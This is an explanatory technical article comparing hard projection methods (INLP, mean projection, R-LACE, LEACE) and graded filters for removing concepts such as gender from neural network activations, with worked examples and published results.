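# Graded versus hard removal of unwanted concepts from model activations

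## What it means to remove a concept from a model's activations

Concept removal, or concept erasure, refers to techniques that edit a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output, to remove information about a property of the input, such as a person's gender or the sentiment of a review. The edit is applied while the network runs, usually as a matrix multiplication at one or more layers, and leaves the weights unchanged. It therefore takes little compute, and whoever runs the model can switch it off. The methods differ mainly in how strongly they edit the activations. Some remove a few directions entirely, while others scale down many directions, each by its own amount.

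### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers as a list of numbers. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. An activation contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a list of weights, one for each number, scaled so that their squares sum to one. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the activation's component along the direction, which is how far the point lies from the origin in that direction.

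A concept often corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. For example, the difference between the average activation for biographies of women and the average for biographies of men is a plausible direction for gender. A more complex concept may need several directions, which together make up its concept subspace. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that concepts form linear subspaces, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) lists intervention experiments among the evidence for it. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) work with a stricter version, in which the subspace holds all of the information about the concept. The difference matters for removal because editing a few directions can remove only the information that lies along them.

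The activations for many texts form a cloud. Its spread along a direction is measured by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the cloud's centre along that direction. The covariance matrix R gives the variance along any direction u of length one as uᵀRu. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the separate coordinates, and its off-diagonal entries measure how much two coordinates vary together. The natural axes of an elongated cloud are the eigenvectors of R, which are perpendicular directions along which the components are uncorrelated. The variance along each axis is the matching eigenvalue. A large eigenvalue means that the activations differ a lot along that axis, but it doesn't identify the source of the variation, which may be topic or wording, as Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*.

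To find out whether activations carry a concept, researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from the activation alone. A linear probe takes the activation's component along one learned direction, adds a constant and guesses from the sign. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, date the boom in such work to between 2016 and 2019, when people asked whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer. A good score shows that a classifier of that kind can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. The score can also be misleading, because the probe may have memorised which words go with which label.

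### Why people remove concepts

Much of this work is motivated by fairness, on the reasoning that a model screening job applicants cannot discriminate by gender if it has no access to gender. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports that language models systematically favour female and Black candidates and disfavour disabled ones in hiring decisions, based on tests of 29 models. Telling a model to be fair may not reliably prevent such bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that these instructions worked in simple test prompts. But when the prompt included a real company's name and culture page, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. When they removed race and gender directions from the activations of open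 models, the gap typically fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%.

Other researchers remove concepts to learn what a model relies on. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes a property and tests whether the model's behaviour changes. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to several language models, removing information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) at every layer. For LLaMA-7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, so the model does rely on that information, though it is harder to say how heavily. A cruder removal method raised the error to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Belrose and colleagues take this to mean that the cruder method also damaged other useful features,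 and that anyone who had used it alone would have overestimated the role of parts of speech.

Developers would also like to suppress some traits, such as toxicity or sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) covers seven traits, including sycophancy, hallucination and humour, not all of which are unwelcome. If the model's text is free of sycophancy, it may not matter much for this purpose whether a classifier could still find traces of it in layer 9.

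### Removal, steering and the choice of multipliers

A related technique, additive steering, adds a fixed vector to the activations, h′ = h + βδ, where δ is typically the difference between two class averages and β sets the strength and sign. Steering moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction, whereas removal changes each activation in proportion to its existing component along the chosen direction.

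Suppose three activations have components 5, 0 and −1 along a gender direction. Subtracting a steering vector of length 3 along that direction changes the components to 2, −3 and −4. The gaps between them stay the same, so a linear probe with its threshold lowered by 3 can distinguish them as well as before. The activation that had no gender component now has one. Deleting the direction sets all three components to 0, while multiplying the original components by 0.2 gives 1, 0 and −0.2.

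Karvonen and Marks preferred removal because they wanted to neutralise race and gender without pushing decisions toward either group. They found that setting the component to zero left some models, including Gemma-3, unable to give a valid answer, so they set it to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. In general, a removal has a reference point c, often zero or the average activation, and acts on the activation's displacement from it, h − c.

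Write that displacement as a sum of components a₁, a₂, … along perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … The edited activation is

h′ = c + m₁a₁u₁ + m₂a₂u₂ + …

and what remains is to choose the directions and the multipliers m. A hard projection allows only 0 and 1. That is what makes it a projection: applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, and 0 and 1 are the only numbers that equal their own squares. A graded filter may use any number in between. Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains a probe, deletes its direction and repeats, is a hard method. So is least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), the smallest edit that defeats every linear probe, although the directions that it deletes and those that it keeps need not be perpendicular. The main graded tool is the conceptor, a matrix that derives its multipliers from the variance along each direction.

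The argument for graded removal is that a direction seldom encodes only one concept. If a direction carries a little information about gender and a lot about profession, a hard projection must either remove it entirely or leave it intact. A graded filter can shrink it instead, but multiplying it by 0.2 destroys no information. Multiplying by five restores the original, and a new probe can compensate by learning larger weights, as Razdan and Balamurugan show algebraically. The model's own later layers can't compensate this way because their weights are fixed. A graded filter might therefore change the model's behavior without hiding anything from a probe. Whether that counts as removal depends on whether the goal is to change the behavior or to hide the concept from probes.

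### What "removed" can mean

Removing a concept can mean that a probe can no longer detect it, that the model's behaviour no longer shows it, or that it is gone and everything else is intact. An edit can meet one of these criteria and fail badly at another.

Testing whether a concept is still readable requires training a new probe on the edited activations. An old probe can fail even when the information remains, because the edit may spoil the direction that probe learned and leave the same information readable along another. Belrose and colleagues use an exact standard called linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant guess. This guarantee covers only linear probes. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, stress that a nonlinear probe can readily recover what a linear method has hidden.

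An intervention can change a model's behaviour while making the original concept easier to read from its activations. Simai and colleagues added steering vectors to the internal states of Llama-2-7B to switch the gender of the words it would produce next. In 92.6% of cases, the model then gave more probability to words of the target gender than to words of the original one. However, newly trained probes identified the original gender of the steered states 99.3% of the time, up from 78.1% before steering. Presumably the steering itself revealed the original gender, because it moved male and female states in opposite directions.

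Conversely, a probe may detect something that the model barely uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke its direction into smaller features. When they deleted features that mattered to the probe but were not among those the model's answer was most sensitive to, 6% of its true-or-false answers flipped. Deleting equally large sets of features that mattered to both flipped up to 27%, and deleting random features flipped about 1%. Removing what a probe detects best may therefore miss much of what drives the output. Even-handed output also doesn't rule out internal differences. In a hiring task, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports internal signals that influence hiring rates and differ between demographic groups even where the decisions do not directly show a difference.

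Collateral damage is the loss of any information or ability other than the target concept. Researchers measure it with probes for other properties or with general ability tests. They also use the edit size, the mean squared distance between activations before and after the edit, which takes less computation. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows all three outcomes in a toy network that squeezes sixteen features into four dimensions, with two of the features, A and B, placed at opposite ends of a single axis. Deleting B's direction reduced the network's detection of B to chance, but more than doubled the error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046, because A needed the same axis. Retraining only the output stage also reduced detection of B to chance and did not harm A, but B remained in the hidden activations. A probe for B on those activations scored 0.867, where 0.5 is guessing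 and 1 is perfect, and restoring a single number in the output stage raised the network's own detection of B from 0.504 back to 0.820.

A concept with its own axis can still be hard to remove cleanly if it is correlated with another concept. Guerner and colleagues imagine a language model for which *walk* occurs only in the plural and *go* only in the singular. One axis stores grammatical number and another stores the verb. If the number axis is deleted, the number is still perfectly predictable from the verb, and deleting the verb axis as well would leave nothing. They therefore score how well the concept is erased separately from how much other information survives, using an artificial distribution in which the two components vary independently. Real text has a milder form of the same problem. In the prompts that Simai and colleagues used, topic alone predicts toxicity 71.4% of the time,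 where chance is 50%, which limits how far any method can erase toxicity without destroying content.

### A two-dimensional example

The methods are easier to follow on a case that fits on paper. Let an activation have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and let z be a concept that takes the values +1 and −1 equally often. Set

x₁ = z + a and x₂ = a + b,

where a and b are independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1, standing in for whatever else the model keeps track of. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each class the covariance is [[1, 1], [1, 2]], the off-diagonal 1 being the noise a that both coordinates share.

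The two classes together form a wider cloud, because the distance between their means adds to the spread. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues use a general formula in which the total covariance is the average within-class covariance plus pqδδᵀ, where p and q are the shares of the two classes and δ is the difference between their means. Here p = q = ½ and δ = (2, 0), so the extra term adds 1 to the top-left entry and the total covariance is [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Its eigenvalues are 3, along (1, 1), and 1, along (1, −1).

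A probe that sees only x₁ is right 84% of the time, and one that sees only x₂ does no better than chance. Combining them still helps, because x₂ contains the noise in x₁, and a probe can use it to subtract some of that noise. The best weights are the inverse of the within-class covariance multiplied by δ, a method that dates back to Ronald Fisher in 1936. Up to scale, they are (2, −1). The resulting score is 2x₁ − x₂ = 2z + a − b. Its mean is +2 or −2 depending on the class, its standard deviation is √2, and its sign is right about 92% of the time. No nonlinear probe can do better, because both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. Real activations may not meet these conditions, so a nonlinear probe might outperform a linear one on them.

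| Direction (scaled to length one) | Total variance | Accuracy of a probe confined to it |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the difference between the class means | 2 | 84% |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 50% |
| (1, 1), the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue | 3 | 67% |
| (1, −1), the eigenvector with the smaller eigenvalue | 1 | 84% |
| (2, −1), the best linear probe | 1.2 | 92% |

"The direction of the concept" is thus ambiguous even in two dimensions. The difference between the means points in a different direction from the best probe, and neither direction is an eigenvector. The direction with the most variance is a rather poor one for reading z. For scale, the crudest possible removal, replacing every activation with the overall mean, has an edit size of 4, the sum of the two coordinates' variances.

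## Hard removal by null-space projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP) to remove gender from word vectors and biographies. Later papers on linear removal usually compare their methods with INLP.

### The procedure

INLP needs a set of activations and a concept label for each. For a concept with two values, each round has three steps.

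1. Train a linear probe to predict the label, and scale its weight vector to length one. Call the result w.
2. Form the matrix P = I − wwᵀ. Multiplying an activation h by P subtracts its component along w and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. The old probe is now useless, because wᵀPh = 0 for every h.
3. Apply P to all the activations and return to step 1.

A probe's null space is the set of vectors it scores as zero, and P moves each activation to the nearest point in that space. The probe's row space contains the directions it uses. With two classes, the row space is the line along w, but a probe for several classes has several weight vectors, so one round may delete several dimensions.

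A new probe trained on the edited activations often still beats chance, so the method is iterative. It is meant to stop when no new linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. In practice, Ravfogel and colleagues ran a preset number of rounds, from 35 to 300 in their main experiments. They call the number in one of these experiments somewhat arbitrary and suggest adjusting it to trade accuracy for fairness.

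After n rounds, the deletions combine into a single projection:

P = I − (w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + … + wₙwₙᵀ)

The formula requires the w's to be perpendicular to each other. This holds if each probe starts from zero weights and is trained by gradient descent on a convex loss, because every training step then adds a multiple of some activation, and the activations no longer have any component along the earlier directions. Other training methods and rounding errors can make the w's non-perpendicular. The published code therefore adds up the projections onto the row spaces and projects onto the null space of the sum, which contains exactly the vectors that every probe maps to zero.

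Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that a single round changes the distance between two activations by at most the difference between their components along w, so activations with equal components stay exactly as far apart as before. But the damage can add up over hundreds of rounds.

### The experiments of 2020

The first test used GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which each word has the same vector in every context. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased and 7,500 neutral ones, ranked by their component along the difference between the vectors for *he* and *she*. A linear probe initially separated the male words from the female ones perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, although a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Ten rounds lowered a linear probe's accuracy to 54.4%, whereas deleting ten hand-picked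 directions, such as *woman* minus *man*, lowered it only to 80.7%. From such results they inferred that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions.

They then tested INLP on 393,423 biographies from the web, using a classifier that predicts which of 28 professions a person has. They measured bias as the gap in true positive rates, which is how much more often the classifier recognises, say, male surgeons as surgeons than female ones. On activations from BERT, a language model from 2018, 300 rounds of INLP nearly halved the average gap, from 0.184 to 0.095. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, even though they retrained the final classifier on the edited activations.

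INLP reduced task accuracy more when the removed concept correlated with the task. An experiment on tweets varied how strongly positive sentiment correlated with African American English. With no correlation, INLP lowered the accuracy of sentiment prediction by one percentage point. When 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones were in African American English, INLP lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%.

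### Why one probe is not enough

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, where x₁ = z + a and x₂ = a + b, the best probe has weights proportional to (2, −1). Deleting that direction leaves only the line along (1, 2), on which the score is

x₁ + 2x₂ = z + 3a + 2b.

This has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of √13, about 3.6, so its sign matches the class about 61% of the time. The second probe can only point along (1, 2), and deleting that direction leaves nothing. INLP has guarded the concept, but its edit size of 4 is no better than that of replacing every activation with the overall mean.

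The weight vector specifies how to read the concept from the activations. INLP removes the vector's entire direction, including its x₂ component, even though the weight on x₂ only corrects for noise.

A projection has to delete δ, the difference between the class means, because *LEACE* proves that linear guardedness holds exactly when all classes have the same mean. A perpendicular projection can make two means equal only if δ lies entirely within the directions it deletes. The best probe in the example points along Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance within each class, and this is parallel to δ only if δ is an eigenvector of Σ. Otherwise, some of the difference remains after the first round. In the example, the distance between the means shrinks from 2 to 0.89. INLP has to continue until the span of its deleted directions contains δ, and each deletion may also remove other information.

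Most of the 2020 experiments used support vector machines as probes, which adds a further problem. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) point out in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that if the classes are separable, only the points nearest to that boundary determine its position. The class means depend on every point, so a projection based only on the nearest points can leave the bulk of the two classes well apart.

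### Does INLP delete unrelated features?

Using x₂ in the example raised the probe's accuracy from 84% to 92%, but Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use unrelated features even when they cannot improve its accuracy. They assume that some coordinates carry the concept, others carry the main task, such as profession, and the concept's coordinates alone separate the classes perfectly. Among the boundaries that use only the concept's coordinates, one leaves the widest gap between the classes. If the task coordinates can also separate the points nearest to this boundary, tilting it slightly to use those coordinates moves all of these points further from it. The other points start further away, so a small enough tilt keeps them outside the original gap. The probe with the widest possible gap therefore gives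 the task coordinates some weight. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if training continues long enough.

Four points are enough to check this. Suppose the first coordinate represents profession and the second represents gender, with (1, 1) and (−1, 3) in one gender class and (−1, −1) and (1, −3) in the other. The second coordinate alone classifies all four correctly, and the nearest points are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The first coordinate cannot separate the classes by itself, since it is +1 once and −1 once in each class. But weighting both coordinates equally increases the distance to √2, the largest possible, so a support vector machine would choose those weights.

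INLP then deletes the direction (1, 1), which moves the point (1, 1) to (0, 0) and (1, −3) to (2, −2). A profession classifier that reads the first coordinate used to give these two people the same score and now gives them 0 and 2, so the removal makes its scores depend on gender. A new probe can still classify three of the four points correctly, so INLP runs a second round and deletes the remaining direction.

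Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that did not use the concept, having been trained on examples that all had the same value of it. A good removal method should have left these classifiers unchanged. In an artificial task, the classifier detected number words and the concept was sentence length. INLP eventually reduced accuracy to 50%, which is chance, at every level of correlation between number words and length, and did so faster when the correlation was stronger. On MultiNLI, where the task was to spot contradictions and the concept was the presence of words like *no* and *never*, accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero.

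Stopping early was not a safe remedy. In the artificial task, when the two labels agreed 80% of the time, the classifier's accuracy started to drop after about seven rounds. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

I find the argument convincing as a criticism of probe directions, but the experiments don't isolate that cause.

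Some of the damage comes from correlation in the data. If the average of a task feature differs between the two concept groups, any method that makes the group means equal has to remove part of that feature, with or without a probe. Linear guardedness therefore requires some of the losses at high correlation, but INLP itself causes the losses that occur without correlation, as in the four points. The damage also depends on when the user stops INLP. Kumar and colleagues let it run until little was left.

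INLP can lower performance even if the model never used the concept, which is a serious problem for amnesic probing. The risk presumably grows with the number of deleted dimensions, which reached 360 in a part-of-speech experiment in *LEACE*.

### Deleting the difference between the means

Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed mean projection, which does not require training a probe. With two classes, it averages the activations in each class, subtracts one average from the other and projects out the resulting direction. It needs n − 1 projections for n classes.

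In the two-dimensional example, that direction is (1, 0). Deleting it leaves x₂ = a + b, which is independent of z, so even a nonlinear probe can only guess z. In the four-point example, the projection deletes the gender coordinate and leaves profession unchanged.

| Directions deleted in the two-dimensional example | Edit size | Best linear accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 92% |
| (2, −1), the first round of INLP | 1.2 | 61% |
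| (2, −1) and (1, 2), both rounds of INLP | 4 | 50% |
| (1, 0), mean projection | 2 | 50% |

Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the GloVe experiment with both mean projection and INLP. One mean projection lowered the accuracy of a linear probe for male and female words to 50.6%, a level that INLP took 14 rounds to reach. They also compared the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words before and after removal. Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, and the full 35 rounds of INLP changed 43.

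INLP improved the agreement between GloVe and human judgements of word similarity more than mean projection did, but most of the improvement came from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with gender. INLP's 35 rounds raised the agreement from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection raised it only to 0.385. Ravfogel's team had suggested that INLP helped by removing an irrelevant gender component. But when Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed mean projection with 34 projections along random directions, the average rose to 0.478, and 35 random projections alone gave 0.447.

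The two methods were closer on the biographies. With BERT, profession accuracy was 75.2% after mean projection and 74.7% after INLP, but INLP reduced the gender gap by 64%, compared with 52% for mean projection.

Outliers are the main weakness of mean projection. Suppose that, after the projection, one class has nine points at 1 and one at −9, while the other has ten points at 0. Both means are 0, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 19 of the 20 points correctly. This doesn't contradict the theorem in *LEACE*, which concerns convex losses such as cross-entropy rather than accuracy. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also propose a kind of multidimensional median, which has a guarantee about misclassified points, but finding it exactly takes too much computation in hundreds of dimensions.

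Spectral attribute removal (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022, *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*) computes the covariance between each coordinate of the activations and each coordinate of the label. It then uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions in the activations that vary most with the label, and deletes the top k. If the label is a single number with two possible values, the covariances form a single vector parallel to δ, so the method is identical to mean projection, as *LEACE* notes.

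Oddly, deleting one direction in Shao and colleagues' GloVe experiment had no effect on gender prediction, while deleting two reduced accuracy to 50.2%. This may be because they coded gender as two columns without first subtracting the overall mean from the activations. The top direction could then mostly reflect that mean instead of gender.

With two directions, the method kept more of the main task performance than INLP but usually removed less bias. On BERT biographies, profession accuracy fell from 80% to 78% with the method and to 69% with INLP, while the gender gap fell from 0.21 to 0.09 with the method and to 0.06 with INLP. Finding the directions took 0.35 seconds, compared with 35 minutes for INLP.

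Shao and colleagues also tried a softer version of their projection, because a classifier trained on the original activations often does badly on projected ones. They mixed the projection with the identity matrix, λP + (1 − λ)I, which multiplies the components P removes by 1 − λ instead of 0. As λ increased, gender and profession accuracy both fell. Above λ = 0.4, profession accuracy fell much more sharply with INLP's projection than with theirs. They acknowledge that an adversary could attack this version, as with any filter that only shrinks components.

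### Choosing the projection against the best probe

INLP finds the best probe, deletes it and only then considers the next one. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, instead look for the projection that leaves even the best remaining probe with the largest possible error. They write this as a minimax game:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ)

Here xₙ is an activation, yₙ its label and θ the probe's weights. P may delete at most k directions.

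For linear regression with squared error and one target, the game has an exact solution. If the rows of X are the centred activations and y holds the centred labels, it is

P = I − XᵀyyᵀX / (yᵀXXᵀy).

The exact solution deletes the single direction Xᵀy, the covariance between the activations and the label. Regression can then do no better than predict the average label. INLP with the same loss would first delete (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which is generally a different direction. In the two-dimensional example, Xᵀy is proportional to (1, 0), so the exact solution is the same as mean projection, while INLP's direction is proportional to (2, −1).

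There is no such formula for classification, and the set of projections is hard to search because a mixture of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) allows the mixtures too. It searches over symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum, alternating between small improvements to the probe and to the matrix. The search therefore passes through graded filters, although Ravfogel and colleagues report that on GloVe it ends close to a true projection.

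R-LACE needed to remove only one direction to bring gender prediction on GloVe almost to 50%. The 2020 estimate of dozens to hundreds was too high because of the way INLP chooses directions. One direction had to be enough, at least by the standard of convex losses, because a concept with two values has only one difference between means. In the same experiment, gender prediction was still above chance after INLP had deleted 20 dimensions. INLP needed only 14 rounds in the mean-projection paper, so the count evidently depends on the set-up. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) reran both methods on GloVe in *Shielded Representations*. Linear probes scored 55.0% after INLP and 53.8% after R-LACE, while nonlinear probes scored above 92% after either.

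The biography experiment is a better test of whether INLP deletes unrelated features, because Ravfogel and colleagues deleted the same number of directions with both methods. The results below are for BERT without further training on the task. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Removal | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
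| None | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

Deleting 100 directions lowered profession accuracy by 7.2 percentage points with INLP but only 1.9 with R-LACE. The damage therefore doesn't depend only on the number of directions, and the ones INLP deleted must have carried more information about professions, as Kumar's team would predict. But INLP did little damage in a version of BERT trained to predict professions, where 100 rounds brought gender prediction down to chance and lowered profession accuracy only from 85.1% to 85.0%.

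All of these methods look for orthogonal projections because an orthogonal projection moves each activation to the nearest point in a given subspace. But an oblique projection onto a different subspace can remove the concept with a smaller edit.

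## Least-squares erasure

LEACE erases a concept with an oblique projection, computed without any training or search. By a theorem, no linear probe can predict the concept better than a constant guess if and only if every class of the concept has the same average activation. A formula then gives the projection that makes these averages equal with the smallest mean squared change to the activations.

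### The guardedness theorem

Linear guardedness, under which no linear predictor beats the best constant guess, has to hold for every convex loss, meaning one for which the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average loss of the separate predictions. Cross-entropy and squared error are convex, but the error rate is not. *LEACE* proves that these conditions are equivalent:

- The activations linearly guard the concept.
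- Every class has the same mean activation.
- Every coordinate of the activations has zero covariance with every class label.

They are also equivalent to statistical parity for linear predictors, a fairness condition that requires every linear predictor to have the same average output in each class.

Equal means and zero covariance are almost the same statement. Let zⱼ be 1 for members of class j and 0 for everyone else. Then

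Cov(xᵢ, zⱼ) = P(zⱼ = 1) · (E[xᵢ | zⱼ = 1] − E[xᵢ]),

which is zero for every coordinate exactly when the mean of class j equals the overall mean.

Equal class means imply guardedness, by Jensen's inequality. A linear predictor b + Ax has average output b + Aμⱼ on class j, where μⱼ is the mean activation of the class. If the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss on the class is at least the loss of that average output. So if all the class means equal μ, the predictor does no better than a constant guess of b + Aμ.

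For the converse, take two classes with labels z = 0 and z = 1 and a logistic probe, which outputs a probability q that depends on b + vᵀx. The derivative of its cross-entropy loss with respect to v is (q − z)x. The best constant guess is p, the share of class 1, and the probe makes this guess when v = 0. If no linear probe improves on it, the average derivative at that point must be zero:

0 = E[(p − z)x] = −Cov(x, z) = −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

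The class means are equal, because if they differed, a small step in v along μ₁ − μ₀ would lower the loss. *LEACE* extends the argument to any number of classes.

### Deriving the eraser

An affine eraser has the form r(x) = Px + b. Let Σ_xz be the covariance matrix between the activations x and the labels. The edited activations have covariance PΣ_xz with the labels, so the eraser guards the concept exactly when PΣ_xz = 0. Many matrices P satisfy this, including the zero matrix, which deletes all information in the activations. LEACE is the solution with the smallest edit size, E‖r(x) − x‖². The best b leaves the mean μ unchanged, so we can solve the problem assuming the activations have mean zero.

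The edit size is a sum over coordinates, so each row of P can be found separately. Row i gives the linear combination of coordinates that best approximates xᵢ while having no covariance with the concept. This combination is easier to find after whitening, which multiplies the activations by W = R^(−1/2), the inverse square root of their covariance matrix. The whitened activations have variance 1 in every direction, and their components along perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.

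We can choose perpendicular axes in the whitened space so that the first few span the columns of WΣ_xz. Only the components along those first few axes covary with the concept. Each original coordinate xᵢ is a weighted sum of all the whitened components, and the constraint forces the weights on those first few components to zero. The other weights should stay the same, because changing one adds the square of the change to the edit size.

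The eraser therefore works in three steps:

1. Subtract the mean and whiten, giving W(x − μ).
2. Delete the directions spanned by WΣ_xz with an ordinary orthogonal projection.
3. Undo the whitening and add the mean back.

The erasure matrix is P = I − W⁻¹ΠW, where Π is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_xz. If the activations don't vary in some directions, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.

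The rows are separate problems, so making the edit smaller in one coordinate doesn't make it larger in another. The same eraser stays optimal if the measure of edit size weights some coordinates or directions more than others.

LEACE deletes at most k − 1 dimensions for a concept with k classes. In the experiment with 18 part-of-speech tags, it deleted 17 dimensions, while INLP deleted 360. LEACE also works for a numerical concept, such as sentence length, but the guarantee then covers only squared error.

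### Why the best edit is oblique

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) points out that the constraint PΣ_xz = 0 does not determine P, because it specifies which directions P removes but not the subspace P projects onto. LEACE chooses the subspace that minimizes the mean squared change to the activations.

In the running example, x₁ = z + a and x₂ = a + b, the covariance matrix is R = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and Σ_xz = (1, 0). P has to send (1, 0) to zero, so both edited coordinates can depend only on x₂. The best approximation to x₂ is x₂ itself. The best approximation to x₁ is its regression on x₂, which has slope Cov(x₁, x₂)/Var(x₂) = ½. LEACE therefore maps

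(x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂).

LEACE's edit size is E(x₁ − x₂/2)² = 2 − 1 + ½ = 1.5, compared with 2 for mean projection. LEACE's edit is smaller because x₁ and x₂ share the noise a, which lets it use x₂ to fill in part of what it deleted. Mean projection ignores this shared noise.

The three-step recipe gives the same answer. Whitening takes the point (3, 2) to about (1.94, 0.94). The concept's direction in the whitened space is about (0.97, −0.26), and deleting it leaves (0.37, 1.37). Undoing the whitening gives (1, 2), which is (x₂/2, x₂).

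For a concept with two values, the formula simplifies to

P = I − δwᵀ/(wᵀδ), with w = R⁻¹δ.

Here δ is the difference between the class means, and w is the direction of the least-squares probe, which is (2, −1) in the example. LEACE moves each activation along δ until its probe score equals the average score. The first round of INLP moves each activation along w until the same score is zero.

| Method | Score it sets to zero | Direction of movement | Edit size | Best linear accuracy afterwards |
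|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, first round | 2x₁ − x₂ | (2, −1) | 1.2 | 61% |
| Mean projection | x₁ | (1, 0) | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | 2x₁ − x₂ | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 50% |

LEACE and mean projection coincide when δ is an eigenvector of R, since w is then parallel to δ.

LEACE makes a smaller edit than mean projection but doesn't preserve more information. In the example, both leave only x₂. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, note that if two projections delete the same directions, an unregularised linear model retrained on the output of either one makes the same predictions. The smaller edit helps when the later layers are fixed, because they receive activations closer to the ones they normally process.

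*LEACE* also derives a version that makes an even smaller edit but needs the concept label whenever the model runs. This version subtracts from each activation the part that a regression on the label predicts. In the example, it replaces x₁ = z + a with a, for an edit size of 1. However, inputs rarely come with labels when a model is in use.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem does not cover nonlinear probes, and it holds exactly only for the data used to compute the means and covariances. A linear probe trained and tested on those same data must perform at chance, so He and colleagues point out that this check is no evidence about new data. They derive the size of the gap that remains between the class means on new data. If the concept was strong to begin with, the squared gap in whitened coordinates is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number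 of fitting examples.

LEACE can leave a concept detectable in activations it was not fitted to. Razdan and Balamurugan fitted it to 120 activations at a time, each with more than a thousand dimensions. On other activations, new probes averaged 66.3% accuracy after the edit, compared with 89.3% before it and 50% for guessing.

More data doesn't help if the association between the concept and the task later changes. In *Measurement-Gated Provenance Attenuation for Frozen EEG Representations*, Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove traces of the measurement set-up from a model's representations of brain recordings. In a controlled test, one set-up accounted for 90% of the fitting trials in one task class and 10% in the other, but for half of the evaluation trials in each class. LEACE barely made the set-up harder to detect, but it lowered an existing task classifier's AUROC (the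 probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) from 0.753 to 0.656. Much of the covariance with the set-up in the fitting data presumably came from the task, so LEACE deleted task information.

Guardedness is also a property of the whole population and can fail within subgroups. Suppose that an activation has one coordinate for profession, +1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and another for gender, +1 for men and −1 for women. There are equally many men and women, and 80% of the men but only 20% of the women are surgeons. Deleting the gender coordinate is not enough, because men still have a higher average on the profession coordinate. LEACE replaces the profession coordinate with profession − 0.6 × gender and sets the gender coordinate to zero:

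| | Surgeon | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| Woman | 1.6 | −0.4 |

Both genders now average zero, as the theorem requires. But among surgeons alone or nurses alone, the number still predicts gender perfectly. Even without knowing the profession, guessing "man" whenever the number is positive is right 80% of the time. This is possible because the error rate is not a convex loss.

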